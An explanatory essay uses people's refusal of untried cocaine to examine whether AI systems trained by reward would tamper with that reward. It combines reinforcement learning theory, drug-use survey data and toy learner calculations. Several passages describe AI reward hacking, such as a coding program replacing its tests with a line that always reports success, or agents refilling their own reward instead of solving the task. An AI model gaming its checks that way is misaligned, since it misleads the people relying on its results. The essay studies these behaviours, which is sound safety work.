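# Avoiding a drug one has never tried: prediction from a model versus learning from experience

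## The argument, and the learning terms it uses

A friend offers cocaine to someone who has never taken it, and the person says no. They have no memory of how the drug affected them, so the refusal must come from what other people told them, what they saw happen to users, what they expect would follow, or perhaps a general habit, such as turning down anything illegal, that has little to do with cocaine.

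The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because engineers train many AI systems by reward: a program scores the system's behaviour, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A capable system might one day be able to interfere with the scoring and give itself any score, much as a drug acts on the brain's reward signal. Some researchers expect a system trained by reward to do this as soon as it can. The person who turns down cocaine gives a reason to doubt this, because people also learn from reward, at least in part, and most of them never take the drug. How well the comparison holds depends on how learning from reward works.

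### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner finds out what to do by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a draft of the field's standard textbook, contrast it with learning from labelled examples, where a teacher supplies the correct answer for every case. A reinforcement learner isn't given correct answers, so it has to try actions to discover which ones bring the most reward.

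An office worker who buys lunch on the same street every day can illustrate three learning terms. *Reward* is the number, or in an animal the brain signal, that the learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. For the worker, it is the signal that comes with the first mouthfuls of a good soup. The *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The worker's policy is to go to the soup stall on cold days. A *value estimate* is the learner's prediction of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. Standing in the queue gives the worker no reward, but it has a high value estimate because it leads to soup.

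*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know, such as walking into the new noodle bar. A learner needs to explore to find better options than the ones that have already worked, but if it always tries new things, it gains little from what it has found. Exploration matters a great deal in the cocaine case because a learner receives reward only from things it has done.

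Learners also differ in how they reach a choice. *Model-free learning* adjusts values or action tendencies directly from the rewards received, without predicting what actions will bring about. After a month of good lunches, the worker turns towards the soup stall out of habit, before thinking of soup. *Model-based choice* means predicting the outcomes of the available actions and evaluating those predictions. The worker reads that the stall will close on Friday and goes elsewhere that day, without first having to find it closed.

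That Friday decision draws on a *world model*, the agent's knowledge of what leads to what, for example that a closed stall sells no soup. An agent may also have a *reward model*, a learned prediction of how rewarding an outcome will be. The worker has never eaten at the noodle bar, but likes ginger and, after reading the menu, expects to enjoy the food. Neither reading the menu nor expecting to enjoy the food gives the worker the reward of eating it. Similarly, a person can correctly believe that cocaine would feel extremely good even though their brain has never received that reward.

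Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes the human brain as running two learning processes at once. One learns about the world from the senses, and the other updates desires from reward. If someone tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, you learn a fact, but your desires don't change. If you try an activity and find it very pleasant, you want to do it again. On this account, facts still influence decisions, because a decision depends on the consequences a person expects as well as on what they want. But learning a fact about a drug does not update a person's desires through reward, as taking the drug does.

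### Tampering with reward, and gaming a task

In the textbook account, reward comes from outside the learner, which can influence it only by how well it acts in its environment. Sutton and Barto write that the agent "cannot alter" the process that sends the reward. In a real machine, that process is usually a computer program, and a capable agent may be able to access it.

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that computes or delivers reward, instead of doing the task that the reward should measure. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) explain that an agent can tamper with either the reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, or that function's input. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is the number of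 diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so its task is to push diamonds into the area. The agent would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the function to count rocks as diamonds, and with the input if it fed the function a false picture of the goal area.

*Specification gaming* means earning reward through an unintended solution without interfering with the reward process. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that ignored the course and collected points by spinning in circles. The game's scoring worked as written. He also gives the example of a program that earns reward when the code it writes passes a set of tests, and that can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes calls this specification gaming too, but by the definitions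 used here it is closer to tampering, because the tests are part of what computes the reward. It would be gaming if the program left the tests alone and wrote the expected answers into its code.

*Wireheading* is an older word for direct stimulation of one's own reward signal, in brains or machines. In the classic case, an experiment Olds and Milner published in 1954, rats could press a lever to send current through an electrode in the brain. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats kept pressing and forgot to eat and sleep. They add that hedonic drugs can also count as raising reward directly. Cocaine therefore serves as a comparison for tampering rather than gaming, because it acts on the signal that food, friendship or success normally produces and doesn't help anyone find a clever route to those things.

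Researchers use "wireheading", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, a loose term for any exploitation of a faulty reward, but distinguishes the two because their remedies differ. Designers can replace an ill-chosen measure with a better one, but to prevent manipulation of the measurement they need a system whose agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead separates terms by when the behaviour occurs. It uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for unintended behaviour after release, when the model may no longer be receiving any reward.

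### The argument in steps

With these terms the inference from the cocaine case runs as follows.

1. A person who has never taken cocaine has never received the reward that cocaine delivers.
2. A reward that a learner has not received has trained nothing in that learner. It has strengthened no habit and raised no value estimate.
3. The person's refusal therefore came from something else, such as knowledge of what the drug does.
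4. An agent trained by reward might likewise decline a reward that is available to it but that it has never received, including the reward it could get by tampering.

The steps spell out a passage in Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, disputes the assumption that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reward will end up pursuing reward itself. That assumption rests partly on convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms, under the right conditions, arrive at the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that if such guarantees applied to people, everyone would become a drug addict.

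His example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with one value estimate for every state and recalculates the entries over and over. In a world without chance, where action a in state s pays r(s, a) and leads to state s′, each round of recalculation sets

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Every round carries value one step further back from wherever the reward lies. Suppose γ is 0.99. Staying at home pays 1 per step for ever, which comes to a value of 100. Cocaine pays 1,000, once, but lies a hundred steps away, so that from home it is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366. After a hundred or so rounds the table favours the journey. In Turner's words, "you're traveling across the world to do cocaine".

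Most people are not, and Turner attributes this to the theorems' conditions failing in real life. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so any practical learner leaves some actions untried, and wireheading can be one of them.

This answer is good against a reward-seeker that learns from experience but weak against one that plans from a model. Value iteration calculates a solution without trying any actions. Sutton and Barto class it as dynamic programming, a family of methods that work from a complete description of the problem, including its rewards. The traveller in the example sets out because the table already contains the drug's payoff, although nobody in the story has tried it. A learner that has only samples does need to keep trying every action to get a comparable guarantee, so Turner's point about exploration holds for it. The point does not apply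 to a planner that has an accurate reward model and picks whatever the model scores highest. Such a planner would seek out cocaine from the start, without having tried it. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, but considers it irrelevant to the systems that engineers actually train.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner narrowed the scope further, saying that the essay addressed model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods store the policy as a large set of adjustable numbers. As the agent acts, they estimate which small changes to the numbers would improve its performance, and make those changes. The reward enters that calculation from outside, and the finished policy need not represent it. Steps 1 and 2 fit this setting closely, because every adjustment comes from actions the agent took and rewards it got. There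 is dispute over how far the conclusion extends. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which ones.

Even in Turner's own setting, the argument applies only to an agent that has never received the reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments in which agents trained with PPO had a reward signal modelled on the satisfaction of a bodily need, and could refill it themselves. Although the total they could gain this way was provably limited, and solving the task was the better course at every setting the experimenters checked, the agents in both tasks relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. They returned to the task when refilling carried a modest penalty. These agents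 did get the reward during training, so they are not a counterexample to the argument, but they show how little protection a model-free learner has once it has stumbled on such a reward. Turner had expected this. He wrote that an agent that happens to press its own reward button early in training will become more likely to press it again, and he advised keeping the button away until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. In a footnote, he compares this to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

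Steps 2 and 3 need some care when the learner is a person. Cocaine's reward has trained nothing in someone who has never taken it, but other rewards have shaped that person's behavior. A liking for strong coffee may make another stimulant sound attractive, and childhood praise for obeying rules may have trained a habit of refusing drugs that doesn't depend on any knowledge of pharmacology. Such a refusal would still come from rewards the person had received, though not from cocaine's.

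Step 4 rests on an analogy between people and artificial learners. Turner thinks humans are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways, so their abstinence shows what reinforcement learners can do. A sceptic may instead take that abstinence as evidence that people do not learn by reward alone, and argue that evolution built in attachments which an artificial agent would lack. It is also uncertain whether the drug's pleasure corresponds to the signal that trains a machine. Turner says in a footnote that he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, the gap between expected and received reward that many learning algorithms use. Step 4 therefore needs the word "might". The human case can at most show that training by reward does not by itself guarantee the pursuit of every available reward.

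Part of the disagreement comes from Everitt and colleagues' definition of an "RL agent" as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. For such an agent, tampering is worthwhile whenever it is possible and raises the reward. Turner is writing about agents trained with reward, and he denies that they must come to optimise it. His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. Finding out whether a given trained system passes that test takes an experiment, because the name of the training method does not settle it.

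### Three ways of not taking something

Agents that have not taken a drug, or have not touched their reward process, can have quite different things going on inside them.

An agent may avoid an option simply because it never comes to mind. Most people go through most days without thinking of cocaine, so they aren't resisting it. Similarly, a coding agent may never edit the file that holds its score because nothing in its task or training has pointed it to the file. To explain this, the argument needs an account of how an agent comes up with candidate actions, which depends largely on exploration. This kind of avoidance is fragile, because one mention of the file may end it.

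The option may also come to mind without being tempting. A person can see cocaine on a table, know what it is, and want it no more than they would want a stranger's blood-pressure tablets. Turner describes a similar case in which a human trains an artificial agent by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent comes to understand what the button does, but Turner asks why it would seize the button when its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish and none about getting reinforced. The agent has added a new fact to its world model, but its motives haven't changed. Turner also describes how thinking about reward can change motives. If someone eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, that thought is strengthened, and they come to care a little more about reward itself. Language models are a harder case because they have read about reward before any reward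 training begins, and Turner later revised his view of them.

Finally, an agent may consider the option and reject it. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which the agent purposely avoids a situation because the reward there would change what it wants. The agent must understand itself and its circumstances and be able to act with foresight. Something must also assign the predicted outcome a low value even when the reward model assigns the drug a high one, and researchers disagree about whether that low value reflects the values of the present self or the later one. Unlike an option the agent never noticed, a rejected option stays rejected as the agent learns more about it, unless it learns that the danger was exaggerated.

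This distinction shows a weakness in the analogy. A person who thinks about addiction and refuses a drug is making a model-based choice, but Turner's essay dealt with model-free methods, which do not by themselves provide that forethought. The most direct prediction from those methods is an agent that does not think of tampering, or is not moved by the idea. Most people probably picture a considered refusal when they hear the example, but that requires forethought, which the training method does not guarantee.

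If an agent leaves its reward process alone throughout an experiment, that tells us little about its motives unless the agent knew it could do otherwise. The same holds for people. Someone who has never been near cocaine may never have had to refuse it, unlike the guest whose friend offered some.

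## How many people refuse cocaine, and how many were never offered it

Most people never take cocaine. Some of them had the chance and declined, but many more never had the chance, so their abstinence is not evidence of how they would have chosen.

### Lifetime and past-year use

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, run by the US government agency SAMHSA, covers civilians who live outside institutions, so it excludes prisoners, for example. The 2025 edition included 60,447 completed interviews, according to Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact*. In that year, 14.1% of people aged 12 or older, about 40.8 million, reported having ever used cocaine, and 1.7%, or 4.9 million, had used it in the past year. Among adults, 15.4% had ever used it and 1.8% had used it in the past year.

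The lifetime figure is the relevant one because it separates people who have received the drug's reward from people who have not. About 36 million Americans have taken cocaine, but not in the past year. They may avoid it partly because they remember it, so they are not examples of people avoiding a drug they have never tried.

Cocaine use is rarer worldwide. UN News (2026), reporting on the UN's *World Drug Report*, gives 25 million users in 2024, which works out at about half a per cent of people aged 15 to 64. In the European Union, 2.5% of people aged 15 to 34 had used it in the last year, according to *Cocaine* (2026), a page from the EU's drugs agency, EUDA. The Italian news agency AgenSIR (2026), covering EUDA's annual report, says 4.3 million Europeans used cocaine in 2025 and 18 million have ever used it.

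All the survey figures depend on people telling the truth about something illegal, and surveys disagree. An analysis of another large American survey, the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), put the lifetime probability of starting cocaine at 6.4%, less than half of SAMHSA's figure, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. On either figure, a large majority of Americans have never taken the drug.

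### Who had the chance

The epidemiologists Michelle Van Etten and James Anthony used data from SAMHSA's survey, then called the National Household Survey on Drug Abuse, to separate the opportunity to try a drug from its use. Interviewers asked people how old they were when they "first had a chance to try" a drug "if you had wanted to", and how old they were when they first used it, "even once". Anyone who gave an age for the chance but none for use had passed up the drug.

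Van Etten and Anthony (1999), in *Comparative epidemiology of initial drug opportunities and transitions to first use*, analysed the surveys from 1979 to 1994. They estimated that 23% of US residents had ever had a chance to try cocaine, compared with 51% for marijuana and 5% for heroin. More than three quarters of the population had therefore never had a chance to refuse cocaine. The vast majority of people who went on to use a drug started within a year of their first chance to try it.

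A second paper, *Male-Female Differences in Transitions from First Drug Opportunity to First Use* (Van Etten and Anthony, 2001), pooled the answers of 87,915 people from the 1991 to 1993 surveys. Response rates ranged from 79% to 84%, and respondents filled in their own answer sheets for sensitive questions, which should have reduced underreporting. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

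| Group | Had a chance to try cocaine | Used it, of those with a chance | Had a chance and never used | Had a chance, of all who never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys 12–17 | 9% | 15% | 7% | 8% |
| Girls 12–17 | 10% | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Men 18–29 | 43% | 50% | 22% | 27% |
| Women 18–29 | 34% | 46% | 19% | 22% |
| Men 30–44 | 46% | 57% | 20% | 27% |
| Women 30–44 | 29% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Men 45 and over | 10% | 33% | 7% | 7% |
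| Women 45 and over | 4% | 26% | 3% | 3% |

Among adults under 45, roughly half of those who had a chance to try cocaine did so. This supports the argument much less than the fact that 86% of Americans have never used the drug. If half of the 23% of Americans who had a chance to try cocaine in the earlier paper also did so, then about 11 or 12% of Americans had used it, a similar share had refused it, and 77% had never had the chance. By this rough estimate, only one in eight of the people who had never used cocaine had ever had a chance to refuse it.

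Among people aged 18 to 44 who did not use cocaine at the age when they had the chance, between a fifth and a quarter used it later. The teenagers' low rates in the table could still rise, since many teenagers had only recently had their first chance.

The main purpose of the 2001 paper was to compare the sexes. Men were more likely than women to have used cocaine, mostly because they were more likely to have had the chance. Once they had a chance, men and women were about equally likely to take the drug, with only a few exceptions among the subgroups. A lower rate of use is therefore not enough to show that a group is better at resisting cocaine.

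Refusal also varied with the drug. Across the ethnic groups in the study, 58 to 69% of people who had a chance to try marijuana used it, compared with 39 to 51% for cocaine and 18 to 30% for heroin. This pattern fits better with people expecting different things from different drugs than with a general rule against illegal drugs, which would apply equally to all three. However, the drugs also differed in price, the company people were in, and whether they might have to use a needle.

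People have some control over whether they get a chance to try cocaine, and this distorts the figures in two ways. People who want cocaine go looking for it, and the survey question does not distinguish the chances they find from unsought offers. The proportion who accept an unsought offer may therefore be lower than half. Also, some people who never had a chance had deliberately avoided one, by leaving certain parties early or dropping certain friends, but the survey counts them with people who lived far from any supply. People who have smoked marijuana are both more likely to get a chance at cocaine and more likely to take it.

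### Heroin in Vietnam

No study shows what people do when almost everyone has the chance to try cocaine, but American servicemen in Vietnam were nearly in that situation with heroin. In 1971 two US congressmen returned from Vietnam and claimed that 10 to 15% of the servicemen there were addicted to heroin. The government commissioned Lee Robins, who had already studied drug use among young Americans, to find out what happened to these men after they came home.

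*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes Robins's method. She and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. Eight to twelve months after the men's return, they interviewed 95% of them about their drug use before, during and after Vietnam, and collected urine from 92%. The urine tests generally agreed with the men's answers.

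Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost around $6 a day. Most users smoked it in cigarettes, so they did not need a needle, and their families were far away. In the random sample, 34% of the men used heroin there, and 43% used an opiate of some kind. About 20% used heroin heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms, such as sweats and trouble sleeping, for two days or more.

The other two thirds of the men did not use heroin, although it was cheap and nearby. If nearly all of them could have had it, as this suggests, two thirds is the best existing estimate of how many people decline a strongly rewarding drug when the usual obstacles are gone. The estimate comes from young men in a war that many of them had stopped believing in, and it cannot show how many considered the drug and rejected it. Heavy drinkers were less likely to use heroin, so some of the men who abstained from it had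 settled on alcohol instead.

The study is better known for its findings on the men's return home. In the months that followed, only 10% used heroin at all, 2% used it more than weekly for over a month, and just under 1% became addicted again. Over three years, 5% were addicted at some point. Even if every man who used heroin after returning had also used it in Vietnam, at least seven in ten of the Vietnam users had stopped.

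Robins asked the men why they had not used heroin at home. Most said it was easy to get where they lived. Their main reasons for not using it were fear of addiction, harm to their health, the risk of arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family. These are all predictions, which makes the study valuable to the argument. But many of the men had already felt heroin's effects, so their abstinence differs from avoiding a drug one has never tried. It is, if anything, more surprising, because a learner driven only by past reward would have had good reason to use heroin again.

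The predictions may not fully explain the drop in heroin use. Hall and Weier attribute it largely to differences in price, purity, availability and acceptance. At home, a $20 street bag was only about 10% heroin, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it. Habits can also be tied to the place where they formed, so a man who smoked heroin to get through boredom behind the lines had no such habit at his parents' house. After the men came home, heavy drinking increased, and they kept using marijuana at similar rates. Marijuana was widely available there and met with less disapproval.

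### How often cocaine leads to dependence

Fear of addiction was one of the veterans' main reasons, and most people would probably give it as their reason for refusing cocaine. Whether that fear rests on an accurate prediction depends partly on how many users become dependent.

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) estimates the risk of cocaine dependence from NESARC data on 2,259 people who had ever taken the drug. According to the results quoted by Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects such findings, 14.8% of users became dependent within ten years of first use and 20.9% over a lifetime. An earlier national survey produced a similar ten-year figure of 15 to 16%, with one in 16 to 20 users becoming dependent within the first year.

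About four users in five, then, never become dependent. A person who refuses because a single line would make them an addict has the forecast wrong, even if the refusal is wise. A better-informed person would set the probabilities against the stakes. Let p be the probability of dependence, b the benefit of using cocaine without becoming dependent, and L the net loss to someone who does become dependent. Leaving every other harm aside, refusing is the better choice when

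p · L > (1 − p) · b

With p at 0.209, this holds if dependence is more than about 3.8 times as bad as the other outcome is good. Many people would put the ratio far higher, so the forecast can support refusal without exaggeration. The risks of arrest, overdose and heart damage would add to the case.

The same calculation shows that people cannot be judging drugs by the risk of dependence alone. The lifetime figure was 67.5% for nicotine and 22.7% for alcohol, both higher than for cocaine, and 8.9% for marijuana. Yet in SAMHSA's survey, 87% of American adults had used nicotine or alcohol. Dependence on cigarettes may seem less bad than dependence on cocaine, but cigarettes and alcohol are also legal, familiar and widely sold, and those differences must account for part of what looks like caution about cocaine.

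Applying the 20.9% to someone who has never used the drug has two further problems. Research of this kind typically relies on what people who have ever used a drug remember about their whole lives, as Cougle points out in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users of Alcohol, Nicotine, Cannabis* (2016). It also groups people who tried cocaine once with people who took it every weekend. The resulting average suits a person deciding whether to try the drug at all, but not a person planning to use it regularly.

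The estimate also comes entirely from people who chose to take cocaine. Lower income, less education and psychiatric illness all predict the move from first use to dependence, and people who refuse may differ from users in these and other ways. The risk they would have faced if they had tried it is unknown. It could be well below 20.9%, or above it if they refused because they knew addiction ran in the family.

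### What non-users have already tried

A person who has never taken cocaine may still know a good deal about drugs from experience. In SAMHSA's figures for 2025, 82.9% of people aged 12 or older had used nicotine, alcohol or an illicit drug at some time. That group includes all cocaine users, and subtracting them shows that about 80% of people who had never used cocaine had used at least one of these substances. Among adults the share was about 86%. At least 38% of the non-users of all ages had tried marijuana.

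Only about a fifth of the people who have never used cocaine have used none of these drugs, and roughly a third of that group are aged 12 to 17. The rest have some experience of a related reward. Someone who has enjoyed the lift of a cigarette and then struggled to quit can generalize from that to a stronger stimulant. Their refusal of cocaine would then rest partly on their own experience, as well as on what they have been told and what has happened to other people. The figures don't show whether such experience makes people more or less willing to try cocaine, since a pleasant evening with wine may make the next drug look more attractive.

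### How much of non-use is refusal

The opportunity figures are more than thirty years old, and current ones could differ. In the US, 14% of people have used cocaine. If about half of those who get the chance still take it, another 14% have had the chance and never used it, which is about one in six of the people who have never used cocaine. The one-half figure may not still hold, because Van Etten and Anthony found that the proportion of people who used a drug after getting a chance rose between 1990 and 1994.

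The argument does not depend on the other five in six, because it needs only people who knew they could have the drug, had never tried it, and still refused. These estimates suggest there are tens of millions of such people in the United States alone. Their refusals are enough to show that a reward learner need not take every available reward, but not that people usually decline when they have the chance, since about half of those who had the chance in the surveys tried the drug.

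The surveys also don't show why some people who had a chance to try the drug didn't take it. They record the age at which a person first had the chance and the age at first use. If the second is blank, the person may have refused because of the dangers, found the drug unappealing, or been unable to get any because someone else had the only bag. Robins's interviewers did ask for reasons, but the men gave them months later, to a stranger, about a drug their families strongly disapproved of. A man who had never been tempted could have sincerely answered that he was afraid of becoming addicted.

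## What a learner that relies on its own rewards does with an untried option

The simplest learner has no world model, gets no advice from others and changes its behaviour only in response to the rewards it receives. It can go its whole life without trying a drug. But it has no aversion to the drug, and one accidental dose can be enough to make it a regular user.

### Three actions and one accident

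The learner keeps a value estimate Q(a) for each action a. When it takes an action and receives a reward r, it updates the estimate for that action:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the reward the learner got and the reward it expected. The learner multiplies this difference by the learning rate, α, and adds the result to its old estimate. Its estimates for the other actions don't change.

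Suppose there are three actions. Work gives an immediate reward of 1, rest gives 0.5 and the drug gives 10. All the estimates start at 0, and α is 0.1. The learner is greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and it happens to try work first.

| | Work | Rest | Drug | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 turn of work | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Work |
| After 10 turns of work | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | Work |
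| After 50 turns of work | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | Work |
| After one accidental dose | 0.995 | 0 | 1.00 | Drug |
| After ten doses | 0.995 | 0 | 6.51 | Drug |

After n turns of work, the estimate for work is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1. This is above 0 from the first turn, so the learner keeps working. The estimates for the drug and rest stay at their starting value of 0 because the learner never tries either. If it had tried rest first, it would have kept resting for ever and never found out that work gives twice the reward.

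Now someone slips the drug into the learner's drink. The estimate for the drug rises to 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1.0. The estimate for work has been approaching 1 from below, so the drug now has the highest estimate, and the learner chooses it on every turn from then on.

One dose is enough here because the drug's reward is ten times that of work and α is 0.1. If the drug's reward were 5, its estimated value would be 0.5 after one accidental dose and 0.95 after two, and would exceed that of work only after a third. A learner with an α of 0.5 would switch after one dose of anything with a reward of 2 or more.

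Designers often build in such accidents. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If ε is 0.1, this learner takes the drug at random about once in thirty turns and has about a 97% chance of taking it at least once in the first hundred turns.

### A harm that arrives fifty steps later

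Suppose that fifty steps after each dose, the learner also loses 20 units of reward, enough to make the drug harmful overall. After the accident the supplier leaves town, so the learner has to go back to work, and it is working when the harm arrives. Its reward for that step is 1 − 20 = −19. The rule updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so the estimate for work falls from about 1 to −1, while the estimate for the drug stays at 1.0. If the supplier comes back, the learner will take the drug.

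If the supplier had stayed, the learner's estimate of the drug would have fallen, but only because the learner happened to still be taking the drug when the first harm arrived. By then, the learner would have taken about fifty doses.

More capable methods can carry a harm back to its cause. Q-learning, one of the standard model-free algorithms, keeps an estimate for each action in each state, and replaces r in the update with

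r + γ · (the highest estimate available in the next state)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If the states record how long ago the dose was, the harm first lowers the estimate for the step just before it. The next time the learner goes through the sequence, the step before that gets worse, and so on. The learner must therefore take the drug about fifty times before its estimate for the dose itself reflects the harm. The discount also matters. With γ at 0.99, a loss of 20 fifty steps away counts as 12.1, which outweighs the 10 from the drug. With γ at 0.95 it counts as only 1.5, and the drug still looks like a good deal.

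In *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, Murphy (2024) describes a faster method, the eligibility trace, which keeps a fading record of recent actions so that a later surprise can update the estimates for all of them at once. The trace shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, about 0.3% of the trace remains after fifty steps. The dose would have raised the drug's estimate by 1.0, and the harm would then lower it by about 0.006.

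A learner of this kind can therefore learn much more easily from a drug's immediate effects than from a job lost a year later. People who refuse cocaine often do so because of harms that come late, so they must have connected those harms to the drug in some other way.

### Learners that adjust probabilities

Policy-gradient methods, the subject of Turner's essay, can work without value estimates. In their simplest form, the learner has a preference θ(a) for each action, and takes action a with probability

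π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (the sum of exp(θ(b)) over all actions b)

When the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, it adds η(1 − π(a))r to its preference for a and subtracts ηπ(b)r from its preference for every other action b, where η is the learning rate.

The drug's payoff enters this calculation only when the learner takes the drug, so an action it never samples gets no direct update. Each reward for work indirectly makes the alternatives a little less likely, but the effect is tiny for a rare action. If the drug has a probability of one in a million and η is 0.1, a reward of 1 for work lowers the drug's preference by one ten-millionth.

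Suppose the learner has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of taking the drug in each episode of training. The chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Roughly nine training runs in ten would produce an agent that had never touched the drug. In a run of a million episodes, the chance of at least one dose would be 63%.

The first dose changes this learner's behavior less abruptly than the greedy learner's. It raises the preference for the drug by about 1 and lowers the preference for work, which the learner had been choosing almost every time, by about 1. Together they multiply the odds of taking the drug by e², or about 7.4, raising its probability to about seven in a million. The expected wait for the next dose falls from a million episodes to about 135,000, and it gets shorter after each dose. After about eight doses, the learner is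 more likely to take the drug than to work.

Language models are in a similar position with most of the texts they could write. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a model gives every permitted text some probability, but many correct answers are too improbable to turn up in any practical number of attempts. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on questions with automatically checked answers, sampling about 1,000 to 16,000 answers per question. Training had mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. In each of the six main comparisons, the original model had also solved at least 98% of the questions that the trained model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every question when it had 2,048 attempts.

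The 2% is low partly because the original models could already solve most of the mathematics questions. For a smaller model with more left to learn, the share was 10%, but it had only 256 attempts per question, so an old ability could more easily look new. Wu and colleagues also trained one model in two ways on the same problems. One way was to imitate example answers, which can show a learner answers it would almost never have produced itself. Trained this way, the model gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six tests. When it learned from reward instead, it lost more than it gained on four of them.

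### Why the guarantees require endless trying

A theorem that guarantees a learner will find the best policy has to exclude cases like the worker who never tries the drug. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives the condition for Q-learning, which is that the learner must keep trying every action in every state forever. Sutton and Barto note in their textbook that no method can guarantee the best behaviour in general unless it keeps updating its estimates for every action in every state. The theorem also restricts the learning rate, and *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows how the two requirements are connected. The learning rates for each action in each state must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move all the way from a wrong starting value to the right one. Since no single rate is larger than 1, the learner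 must try the action infinitely often. The squares of the rates must have a finite sum, so that random variation in the rewards eventually averages out.

One try would be enough to judge an action if it always gave the same reward. When rewards vary, a good option can disappoint the first time. Sutton and Barto ran greedy learners on 2,000 random problems with ten options each, and the learners settled on the best option in only about a third of them. In the rest, the learner got poor rewards from its first tries of the best option and never went back to it. Someone whose first line of cocaine only made them feel sick might avoid the drug for the same reason.

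Turner says real life does not meet these conditions, but policy-gradient learners can succeed under weaker ones. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the simple method described above ends up choosing the best action with probability 1, at any constant learning rate, provided that no choice affects later ones and no two actions have the same average reward. The proof does not assume that the learner tries every action infinitely often. It first shows that the learner can't settle on one action and stop sampling all the others, and then that it must converge on the best action.

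This result makes it hard to derive lasting abstinence from model-free learning alone. The formula for π(a) never gives an action zero probability, so with unlimited time the learner finds the drug and stays with it. Real training runs are finite, however, and the theorem gives no useful limit on how long the learner will take to do this.

Some faster methods lack even this guarantee. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, study the natural policy gradient, which divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. In the example, one dose at a probability of 10⁻⁶ would add 0.1 × 10 / 10⁻⁶, or a million, to the drug's preference, and the learner would almost certainly choose the drug from then on. Such large updates can also make the learner settle on work before it ever tries the drug. Mei and colleagues prove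 that this method has some chance of settling permanently on any available action, even the worst. They note that researchers often treat PPO, one of the methods Turner had in mind, as a version of it. PPO limits how far an update can move a probability, so it would not make such a jump, but their result shows that whether a learner ever tries the drug can depend on details of the algorithm and on luck.

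### What else decides the fate of an untried option

The greedy worker never tried the drug partly because all its estimates started at 0. If they had started at 12, every action would have returned less than its estimate. One turn of work would have lowered the estimate for work to 10.9, and one turn of rest would have lowered the estimate for rest to 10.85, while the estimate for the drug was still 12. The learner would have taken the drug by its third turn and eventually settled on it. Some designers use such optimistic starting values to make a learner explore. Others use a rule called UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty and tries every option once before repeating any.

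A pessimistic start has the opposite effect. If the drug's estimate begins at −5, one accidental dose raises it only to −3.5, and it takes five doses for the estimate to exceed the one for work. The learner has some protection against accidental doses only because someone set the starting estimate that low.

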